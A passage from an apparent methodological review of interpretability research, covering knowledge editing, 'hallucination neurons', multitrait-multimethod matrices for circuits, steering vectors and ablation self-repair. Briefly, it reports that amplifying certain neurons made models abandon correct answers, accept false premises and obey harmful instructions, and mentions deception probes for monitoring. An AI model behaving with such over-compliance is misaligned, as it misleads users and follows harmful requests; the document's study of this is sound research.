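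ROME, a later editing method, has similar problems. It changes a fact by editing the MLP weights in a layer that activation patching identifies as important. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of knowledge neurons and ROME points out that such a layer might store the fact or might process everything about its subject. Disrupting a layer that stores only the Eiffel Tower's location should not affect what the model says about the tower's height, whereas disrupting one that processes everything about the tower should impair answers about both. The *Case Study* leaves most such comparisons blank in its results table, including whether patching would identify the same layers for grammar. Niu and colleagues had tried patching on grammar, and they no longer saw the supposed division of labor between MLP layers that recall facts and attention layers that copy them. They also found it missing for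 many facts.

Researchers also need to decide which related facts an edit should change. The *Case Study* counts it as a side effect if a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome no longer places it in France. But a model that had really learned the new location should place the tower in Italy. Niu and colleagues apply this stricter idea of knowledge, and count it as a failure when a model edited to give Rome as Canada's capital still completes another sentence with Ottawa as the capital. A fact unrelated to the edit, such as the tower's height, would make a good comparison task for specificity.

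### Hallucination neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier can predict from fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons when the model will hallucinate, or state something false as if it were true. The researchers asked models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They trained the classifier on these contributions with an L1 penalty, which sets most neurons' weights to zero, and called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons".

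In six models, classifiers using the H-Neurons were usually much more accurate than classifiers using the same number of random neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, accuracy on trivia questions was 76.9% with the H-Neurons and 62.0% with random neurons. One exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that do not exist, where random neurons did better (50.6% against 43.1%). Classifiers using random neurons scored above 50% in every other test, so information about hallucination is not confined to the H-Neurons.

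Gao and colleagues kept only questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so correct and incorrect answers came from different questions. An important rival explanation is that the neurons respond to obscure subjects, which tend to produce wrong answers. A better test would compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question, but the filter removed the questions that had both.

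Gao and colleagues also scaled the neurons' activations up and down. Higher activations generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. They interpret this as a general tendency toward "over-compliance". If they are right, "hallucination neuron" is too narrow a label. But they report no random-neuron control for these interventions, and general damage to the model could explain some of the results. For instance, a damaged model might also abandon correct answers more often when challenged.

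*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined these claims in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model, using general trivia, biomedical questions and web search questions. It proposed five checks for any such claim.

| Check | Result that would cause concern | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than about 30% of the neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with an outside neuron | 19 of 22 did |
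| Refitting on resampled data | Average Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Refitting with an L2 penalty | Fewer than half of the neurons rank at the top again | 0 to 25% did |
| Suppressing random neurons from the same layers | Random neurons have the same effect | Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% for H-Neurons and 48.2% for random neurons |
| Repeating the search on other datasets and models | Little or no overlap | Pairs of datasets shared 4, 1 and 0 neurons |

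The first three results follow from how the L1 penalty works. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, so it is 2 whether one neuron has all the weight or each has 1. An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 if one neuron has all the weight and 2 if they share it equally, so it favors sharing. Real neurons are never exactly identical, and L1 tends to keep whichever fits the training sample slightly better. With a different sample, it may keep the other one and the classifier can be just as accurate, so the choice is arbitrary with respect to what the neurons do.

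Cavus and colleagues do not report how often a randomly chosen neuron has a correlation above 0.7 with some other neuron, so the first result may be typical of the whole model. If it is, the selection is more likely to be arbitrary, which would not support the claim that the selected neurons are special. The overlap between datasets suggests some shared structure. General trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, whereas two random sets of the same size, drawn from the model's 348,160 neurons, would share about 0.0002 neurons on average. No neuron appeared for all three datasets, but classifiers transferred between them better than chance. For example, the classifier trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. Different small sets of neurons can therefore carry much of the same signal.

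The claim that H-Neurons help to detect hallucinations held up, but the claim that these particular neurons are the only location of hallucination did not. Cavus and colleagues say that their detection gaps exceed the original ones on two datasets, but the gaps are not directly comparable because theirs are the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5, while the original ones are the amount by which accuracy exceeds that of a classifier that used random neurons.

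Cavus and colleagues also conclude that the causal claim holds, but their evidence for this is weaker. Suppressing random neurons produced more than half of the 2.4-point loss in accuracy. Their significance test compared the suppressed model with the intact one, not with the random control, so it does not show that the remaining 1-point difference is real. The reason for the loss is also unclear. Their scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so accuracy could have fallen because the model became more willing to admit that it did not know, as the over-compliance account predicts. It could equally have fallen because the model became worse at answering questions in general, which they acknowledge they did not test. They did not repeat the experiments on false premises, flattery or harmful instructions, so the broader "over-compliance" label still depends on the original interventions,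 which had no random-neuron control.

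## The multitrait-multimethod matrix applied to circuits

Tests of convergent validity apply different methods to the same capability, whereas tests of discriminant validity compare different capabilities. The results are hard to judge when researchers run the two kinds of test separately. Suppose two methods for finding arithmetic heads produce sets with a Jaccard index of 0.25. That overlap is encouraging if one method's sets for arithmetic and translation hardly overlap, but not if their index is 0.5. The multitrait-multimethod matrix puts both comparisons in one table.

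### The four kinds of cell

To build a matrix, a researcher chooses at least two constructs and two methods, and measures every construct by every method. For example, the constructs could be addition and translation, and the methods ablation and probing. Each head in a model then gets four scores: the accuracy the model loses on each task when the researcher ablates the head, and how well a probe can read each task's answer from the head's output. The researcher correlates every pair of scores across the heads, which produces four kinds of cell.

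| Cell | Example | What can raise the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct, same method (the reliability diagonal) | Ablation scores for addition from two halves of the prompts | The construct, the method |
| Same construct, different methods | Ablation and probing scores for addition | The construct |
| Different constructs, same method | Ablation scores for addition and translation | The method, or a real link between the constructs |
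| Different constructs, different methods | Ablation scores for addition and probing scores for translation | A real link between the constructs, or between the methods |

A multitrait-multimethod matrix needs methods that each measure more than one trait. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for the text that language models produce. It lists nine measures, such as how far a model's answers shift when someone paraphrases the question. But each way of varying the prompt appears under only one trait, so the list provides no correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Researchers need those correlations to see how much the method contributes to the scores.

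Campbell and Fiske set out four criteria for reading a matrix:

1. Correlations between different methods for the same construct should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. They should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither construct nor method.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method.
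4. The constructs should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used. If addition is closer to subtraction than to translation under ablation, it should be closer under probing too.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the others discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second, though it may seem too obvious to mention. In a 1934 study they reprint, schoolchildren rated their classmates and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with courtesy scores on the association test. Ratings of honesty correlated slightly better with those same courtesy scores, at .14. The association test's low reliability, .28 for courtesy, does not explain the result, because correcting for the reliability of both measures raises the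 .13 only to about .27. The children seem to have formed a general impression of each classmate and rated every trait accordingly.

### A model of the scores, with an invented example

The usual way to explain such results is to treat each score as a sum:

score = a × trait + b × method + error

Here the trait part is the part of the score due to the construct, and the method part is the part due to how the construct is measured. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* gives the general version, with several traits and methods, and assumes that the trait, method and error parts are uncorrelated.

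The following numbers are invented. Let a and b both be 0.6, and scale the scores and their trait and method parts to have a variance of 1. The trait then accounts for 36% of the variance, the method for another 36%, and error for the remaining 28%. Suppose the true correlation between addition and translation, φ, is 0.3, because some heads help with both, and the two methods are unrelated. The model then predicts:

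- same construct, same method: a² + b² = 0.72
- same construct, different methods: a² = 0.36
- different constructs, same method: φa² + b² = 0.47
- different constructs, different methods: φa² = 0.11

The full matrix looks like this, with reliabilities in parentheses.

| | Addition, ablation | Translation, ablation | Addition, probing | Translation, probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, ablation | (0.72) | | | |
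| Translation, ablation | 0.47 | (0.72) | | |
| Addition, probing | 0.36 | 0.11 | (0.72) | |
| Translation, probing | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.47 | (0.72) |

A researcher who studied only addition would see a reliability of 0.72 and a correlation of 0.36 between methods, and might be satisfied. The matrix shows that ablation scores for addition correlate more strongly with ablation scores for translation than with probing scores for addition. The matrix therefore meets the first two criteria but fails the third. The fourth criterion requires at least three constructs, because a single relationship between two constructs gives no pattern to compare.

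This failure can occur even when the method matters less than the trait. The third criterion fails whenever b² is greater than a²(1 − φ), which here means any b above 0.50. If the constructs were addition and subtraction, with a true correlation of 0.9, a b of 0.19 would be enough. A small method effect is therefore most likely to cause the failure on related tasks, which are the best tests of an arithmetic label.

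### Correlating over components, inputs or models

Psychologists nearly always correlate scores over people. Interpretability researchers have to choose what takes the place of people, and different choices answer different questions.

Correlating scores over components, as in the example, tests the localization claim that both methods pick out the same heads for addition and a different set for translation. The result depends on which components the researcher includes. Campbell and Fiske warn that a sample with a restricted range lowers correlations, so two methods may agree well across all 1,024 heads in a model but poorly across the 20 strongest. Mixing types of component can raise correlations. If MLP blocks matter more than heads for every task, scores for any two tasks will correlate, even if the tasks use different heads.

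Correlating over inputs suits the monitoring mapping, where each answer takes the place of a person. For example, a deception probe's scores should correlate more strongly across answers with other signs of deception than with signs of uncertainty. Results over components can't show whether they do, because a head can be essential to a capability and still be a poor indicator of it.

Correlating over models tests whether models that are strong in one respect are also strong in another. Size is a common cause that is hard to avoid, because larger models tend to be better at most things. Sakhawat and colleagues cite research in which simple factor models of language models' scores mostly tracked model size. Models from the same family also have much in common, so 14 of them provide less evidence than 14 unrelated people would.

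### Two attribution methods on six tasks

No published study of components appears to report a complete matrix, but Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* comes close. They extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3.2, and one of Qwen3. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), a multiple-choice task about the colors of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a science exam called ARC. Each task had 1,000 prompts for finding circuits and 200 others for testing them.

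They used two attribution methods. *EAP-IG* (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) compares a prompt x with an altered version x′ that has a different answer, and gives component c the score

[A(x′) − A(x)] · G

where A is the component's activation and G is the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability with respect to that activation, averaged over five points on the path between the two prompts. *RelP* (relevance patching) also multiplies a difference in activation by a gradient, but modifies the gradient calculation so that the total attribution stays the same from one layer to the next.

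Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of components for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and again with individual MLP neurons. If tasks count as constructs and attribution methods as methods, a reader can fill in most cells of a multitrait-multimethod matrix from the paper and its appendices, although the paper does not present its results that way.

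| Cell | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, same method | No direct measure | No direct measure |
| Same task, different methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | At most 0.12 on average |
| Different tasks, both RelP | About 0.38 | At most 0.12 on average |
| Different tasks, different methods | Not reported | Not reported |

The entries are Jaccard indices rather than correlations, but the same criteria apply. For heads and MLP blocks, the overlap of 0.23 is above the chance level of about 0.05 for sets of this size, but it fails the third criterion because it is lower than the overlap between different tasks under either method. An EAP-IG circuit for addition overlaps more, on average, with EAP-IG circuits for other tasks than with the RelP circuit for addition. The two methods are also closely related, which should have made agreement more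 likely.

### Why one method finds similar circuits for different tasks

Much of the EAP-IG overlap arises because the method tends to select MLP blocks, most strongly in Gemma. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits have about 23 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Two sets of 22 blocks drawn at random from 26 would have an expected index of about 0.73. Component counts in the appendices imply an average overlap between tasks of roughly 0.8 in the two Gemma models, so most of that overlap could arise even if the selection of MLP blocks were unrelated to the task.

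The same preference limits agreement with RelP. In Gemma 2 2B, the RelP circuit for IOI has about 17 heads and four MLP blocks, while the EAP-IG circuit has about one head and 21 MLP blocks. The two could share at most five components, which would give an index of 0.13. This is method variance, because each method favors a type of component whatever the task.

The evidence is less clear for the other three models. By the same counts, their EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlap by about 0.35 to 0.45. In the two Llama models, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlap by 0.15 to 0.45, so some tasks may pass the third criterion. The average of 0.56 therefore overstates the problem outside Gemma.

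The matrix also lacks a reliability diagonal. The closest measure is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, which Li and Subramani call *reuse*. With heads and MLP blocks as components, median reuse was 88.6% for EAP-IG and 78.4% for RelP, but with neurons it was only 3.9% and 4.5%. However, reuse describes how much circuits differ between prompts, and a task's circuit could be stable even if they differ a lot. For example, a neuron that appears in the circuits of 60% of prompts would pass the 50% threshold in almost any random half of the 1,000 prompts. Measuring reliability would require extracting a circuit from each half and comparing the two. High reuse could also be a method effect, because a method that nearly always chooses MLP blocks will choose much the same components for every prompt.

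The other gap is the overlap between circuits that different methods find for different tasks, such as the EAP-IG circuit for addition and the RelP circuit for IOI. Nobody can check the second criterion without it. If this overlap were also about 0.23, the two methods' circuits for the same task would overlap no more than their circuits for unrelated tasks, so their agreement would provide no evidence of a circuit for that task. If it were close to 0.05, the agreement would be modest but specific to the task. Calculating this overlap requires no new experiments, since the circuits already exist.

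### What ablation adds

Li and Subramani also ablated each circuit and measured the effect on every task. Their *specificity gap* for task A is

gap(A) = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks B

where D(A, B) is the accuracy lost on task A when they ablate task B's circuit. A gap near zero means that the task's own circuit does no more damage than the others.

| Specificity gap, in percentage points | EAP-IG | RelP |
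|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results: 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was over 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

The near-zero gap for EAP-IG is weaker evidence against specific circuits than it looks. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, ablating the circuit removes 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Little of the model's ability on any task is likely to survive that, and if every circuit destroys every task, the gap has to be near zero. Smaller circuits are a better test. In most models, when circuits included only the top 1% of components, ablating the addition circuit damaged addition more than ablating other circuits did. At 5%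 and above, the circuits for nearly all tasks were no longer specific.

The large circuits also weaken a separate result about necessity. Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of components from outside it, matched for size and type. Removing EAP-IG circuits lowered accuracy more than removing the random sets did, by 56% of the model's original accuracy. For RelP circuits, the difference was only 11%. But a random set cannot match a circuit that contains 24 of 26 MLP blocks, because only two are left to choose from, so some of EAP-IG's advantage may come from removing MLP blocks that its controls had to leave in place. With neurons, where matching is easy, the methods were about equal, at 49% and 50%. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it uses no random sets.

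Neurons look much better on discriminant validity. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.12 on average, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.16. The margin is small, but 0.16 is far above chance. A typical EAP-IG circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 2,200 of the model's 239,616 neurons, so two random circuits of that size would have an overlap index of about 0.005. Only the easy and hard halves of ARC had a high overlap between tasks, at 0.35 to 0.56 depending on the model and method. Both halves come from the same exam, so it would be reasonable to treat them as one construct.

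Neuron circuits, however, are less consistent across prompts. Only about 4% of the neurons in a prompt's circuit belong to the task's circuit, so "the addition neurons" describes a small part of what the method finds on any particular addition problem. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder features, which had a similar specificity gap to neurons and were only slightly more consistent. The result therefore depends on the unit of analysis, because heads and MLP blocks give stable circuits that are not specific to a task, while neuron circuits are specific but vary between prompts.

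### Two exceptions, and a case for real sharing

Addition was an exception among the circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani divided the components of each pair of circuits into shared components and those that only one task used, this time keeping only components that appeared for every prompt. For the other five tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage. For addition, ablating the components that only addition used removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. That is good discriminant evidence within this set of tasks, though none of the others involved numbers in the way that subtraction or copying an operand would.

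IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its circuit left accuracy unchanged. The experiment with sparse autoencoder features suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts in Gemma 2 2B also had no effect on accuracy, but ablating the top features for each individual prompt reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. A circuit built from components shared across prompts can therefore miss the mechanism if the model uses different features for the same task on different prompts.

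They also suggest that overlap between tasks need not be a failure, because models may learn general-purpose operations, such as retrieving a relevant item from the text, and use them for many tasks. In the score model, φ would then be high and the overlap would reflect real sharing. They examined the 14 MLP blocks and three heads that all six EAP-IG circuits shared in Llama-3.2-3B. One head directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, where heads often attend when no other token is relevant to them. Another directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in IOI. A head that attends to the important tokens in any task is a plausible example of real sharing, although the researchers did not test what it does with those tokens.

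However, real sharing of components between tasks cannot easily explain the whole pattern. If both methods detected the same shared components, those components would raise the agreement between methods as well as the overlap between tasks. The gap between 0.56 and 0.23 must come from components that EAP-IG selects for many tasks and RelP does not. These components might still be important, if EAP-IG correctly selects them and RelP wrongly omits them, but then the methods also differ on which components the tasks share.

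In the multiple-choice tasks, the trait can be hard to separate from the method. Under RelP, the circuits for the color task and the two ARC tasks overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86, although naming an object's color has little to do with science. All three tasks require the model to answer with a letter. Someone studying scientific knowledge would call this method variance, while someone studying how models choose between options would call it the trait. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about questionnaires, where one researcher may want to remove the tendency to agree with every statement and another may want to study it. For this reason, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend analyzing both sides of the matrix in the same way. For circuits, that would mean adding prompt format as another dimension and asking every question both with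 and without lettered options.

### A steering matrix for psychological traits

The true overlap between the circuits for addition and IOI is unknown, so there is nothing to compare a measured overlap with. For psychological traits, researchers can make a similar comparison using how the traits correlate in people. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used data from 272 Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires, which provided scores on 16 scales, including loneliness, life satisfaction and several kinds of empathy.

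In an exploratory experiment on Llama 8B Instruct, they built a 16-by-16 matrix of steering effects:

1. They gave the model a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer items from the others as that student would.
2. For each scale, they fitted a regression that predicted the students' scores from the model's activations. The regression weights defined a direction for that scale.
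3. They added each direction to the residual stream at seven strengths, and recorded how the model's expected answer changed on items from each scale.

The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which answers on scale j change as the model moves along direction i. Some directions may raise every answer, and answers on some scales may be easier to shift. To remove these general effects, Hsu and colleagues subtracted each row's average and each column's average and added back the overall average. The remaining pattern correlated with the correlations between scales in the human data at r = 0.28 (p = 0.009).

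This tests something like Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion, with steering as one method and human questionnaires as the other. If lonely people tend to be less satisfied with life, steering toward loneliness should lower the model's life satisfaction scores. The correlation suggests that steering captures some of this structure, but the evidence is fragile. A second run, which took directions from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring profiles, gave r = 0.14 (p = 0.216). It used 36 pairs of scales instead of 120, because the researchers kept only the nine most reliable directions. They also report that results varied with the layer and with how they found the directions.

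The comparison leaves out the diagonal, where the steered and measured scales are the same. It therefore does not test whether the loneliness direction changes answers about loneliness more than answers about anything else, which is the main thing its label implies. A match with human correlations also cannot distinguish an internal representation of loneliness from a learned association between the words in the two questionnaires. Hsu and colleagues found that similarity in wording explained little of a related result about the angles between directions, but they did not repeat the check for steering.

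What a correlation can show depends on the unit it is computed over, and the same study uses two. The human correlations are across students. Another analysis correlates two properties across 14 models: how closely the angles between a model's directions matched the human pattern, and how strongly the model exaggerated human correlations in its answers. The correlation was 0.68 and hardly changed after controlling for model size. It was 0.90 among the seven models trained to follow instructions and 0.17 among the other seven, but with groups this small the difference was not statistically significant. Even a reliable correlation would show only that models with one property tend to have the other, not that a direction labeled "loneliness" measures loneliness in any one model.

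### Limits of the matrix

Related methods can make a matrix look better than it should. In the invented example, suppose the method parts of ablation and probing scores correlate at 0.5, perhaps because both depend on the same unusual prompts. The correlation between methods for the same construct then rises from 0.36 to 0.54. This exceeds the 0.47 between different constructs under the same method, so the matrix passes the third criterion even though each method affects the scores as much as before. The correlation between different constructs under different methods also rises, from 0.11 to 0.29, so the same-construct correlation still exceeds it by 0.25. Campbell and Fiske therefore expected researchers to find, at best, evidence of relative validity, meaning agreement beyond what the methods share. This makes the overlap missing from Li and Subramani's results especially valuable.

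Discriminant evidence covers only the constructs in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske consider two clearly different methods enough to establish convergence, but note that no study can separate a trait from all others. Their example is social poise, which is easy to distinguish from an interest in art but must also be distinguished from leadership.

Noise can also distort the comparison. If probing scores are unreliable, the correlation between ablation and probing scores falls while the correlation between two sets of ablation scores does not, so ablation appears to have a larger method effect than it really has. This is another reason to measure the reliability diagonal.

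Researchers could try to estimate a and b directly instead of judging cells one by one. Psychologists do this with factor models, which estimate the trait and method parts that best reproduce the whole matrix. According to Marsh and colleagues, the version closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible results such as negative variances, even on simulated data built to fit it. Simpler versions are more stable but restrict the method effects in advance, and experts disagree on which to use. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, note that many applications produce at least one method factor with no significant effect. They suggest that researchers often fit a model designed for interchangeable methods, such as raters randomly chosen from a group, to methods that differ in kind, or the reverse.

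Factor models usually assume that trait and method effects are unrelated, which may not hold for circuits. EAP-IG is biased toward MLP blocks, but MLP blocks may really matter more than heads for many tasks. If they do, the method's bias correlates with the trait it is meant to measure, and a factor model could attribute the shared variance to either one.

Marsh and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the original criteria. Researchers measure each combination of construct and method with several indicators, use them to estimate correlations free of random error, and then test each criterion statistically. For circuits, the indicators could be scores from separate batches of prompts. However, Marsh and colleagues demonstrated their approach on data from 18,047 people, and Gemma 2 2B has only 234 heads and MLP blocks. Researchers can reduce noise by adding prompts, but they cannot add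 components. The components are also not independent, because each affects the inputs of those in later layers. Standard significance tests over components would therefore tend to overstate how certain the results are.

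## What interventions show about a component's role

Hu and colleagues argue that a successful intervention shows less about what a component does than it seems to. It can establish *causal relevance*, which means that changing the component changes the behavior, but it does not by itself establish the component's *causal role*, the operation it performs, because the same effect may fit several accounts of that operation. Researchers still commonly treat a successful intervention, unlike a successful probe, as settling what a component does.

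One recommended way to test a role is to state the proposed operation first, then work out what an intervention should change, where and when, and what it should leave alone. Suppose a researcher thinks that a head copies the second operand of an addition problem. A more informative test than zeroing the head is to run the model on 37 + 25 but replace the head's output with the one it produced on 12 + 48. If the head copies the second operand, the model should answer 85 (37 + 48). If the head computes the sum, the model should answer 60, and if the head is irrelevant, the answer should stay at 62.

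Even this test depends on the assumptions that the rest of the model works as usual and that the patch acts through a route the model normally uses, and either assumption can be false.

### Compensation after ablation

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

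Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured *self-repair*, in which the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head's output is replaced. They compared the head's *direct effect*, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with how far that logit fell when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up about 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the replacement.

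Some of this repair happens without any other component taking over the head's work. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by less and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then for a head with no later components

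Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 then lowers the logit by 0.51, but the rescaling adds 0.30, so the net drop is only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one, which is that the components that seem to step in were already pushing against the removed signal. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons per model carry just over half of the effect. Instead of deleting this core signal, they set it to a series of doses λ. A dose of 1 is the intact model, 0 removes the difference between true and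 false, and −1 gives the neurons their values from the opposite statement. They then fitted a line to each later direction's contribution to the correct verdict:

E(λ) = own + γλ

An invented neuron with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1.0 in the intact model, working against the correct verdict, and +0.5 without the core signal. A researcher comparing only these two states might call it a backup that switches on after damage, although it follows the same rule throughout. Testing intermediate doses can distinguish these accounts, because a switch's contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted most of the variation at doses in between (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

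In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same linear law, each with a negative slope. "Backup head" may therefore be the wrong label for some components, because it implies that their function is to take over after damage. But the lines describe averages over prompts, so they don't explain the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda emphasized.

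Researchers can reduce the problem by ablating components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of finding eight known backup heads in GPT-2. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model was slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed gave an AUROC of 0.94. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on a brain region that plans movements in mice. When neuroscientists briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, activity had not recovered by the end of the planning period, which suggests that each hemisphere can restore activity in the other.

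### Patches that open an unused pathway

Patching can have the opposite fault and make an unimportant component look important. The risk is greatest when researchers patch only one direction within a component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it always equals x. The output comes entirely from h₃, because h₁ holds the input but isn't connected to the output, and h₂ is connected but always 0.

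Now suppose the input is 3, and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 7, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as for an input of 7. The patch produced this match by using the difference between the inputs in h₁, which the output ignores, to activate h₂, which is normally inactive. From the match alone, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to carry its input.

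Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on the IOI task, where the model uses a signal about which name came first. They searched for a direction in the layer 8 MLP block that would reverse this signal when patched, although earlier work had found no significant contribution from that block. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the block's entire activation, which includes everything the direction carries, increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They still found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, which are very unlikely to represent the order of names.

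A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so on average the model favored the wrong one. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads cannot read, and patching the entire stream gave 123.6%. Patching a single direction can therefore be informative, but researchers need to compare it with patching the whole component.

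### Different directions and circuits with the same effect

Even an intervention that works through a normal route may not single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes to an activation affect the logits, so that adding a steering vector v changes them by about Jv. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

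J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Steering with v plus any multiple of v₀ then has the same effect as steering with v, so no test of the model's output could show which of these vectors is the "honesty direction".

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two models. Adding a random vector perpendicular to v changed a classifier's rating of the text by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54), but the ratings they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Such a small difference could also arise if neither vector changed the ratings much.

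These experiments support the conclusion that quite different vectors can produce similar ratings, which is a problem for any label that depends only on the ratings. They do not show that the vectors are interchangeable in the strict sense of the argument. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9, so the added vector affected the output even if it did not affect the rating. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that most directions have no effect because activations hardly vary along them, but their 200 prompts could reveal variation along at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. A direction along which activations never vary can also still affect the output, as h₂ does in the three-unit network. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer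 8 that every later component ignored.

Circuits have a similar problem, because many different ones can perform the same task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates. The figure of 85 overstates the number of separate mechanisms, because it can include both a circuit and a larger one that contains it.

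The ambiguity remained when Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one of the inputs, A and B, is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only A is 1 or only B is 1. The researchers looked for neurons whose activations matched an algorithm's intermediate steps, then intervened on those neurons to see whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions could not establish which one the network used.

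The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these results suggest, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to find out.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Other researchers replied to Makelov's results by arguing that a direction can be a useful explanation if it lets people predict and control the model. This argument supports using the direction to control the model, but anyone who labels it "the direction that carries name order" also claims that the model uses it to carry name order.

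### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing changes it

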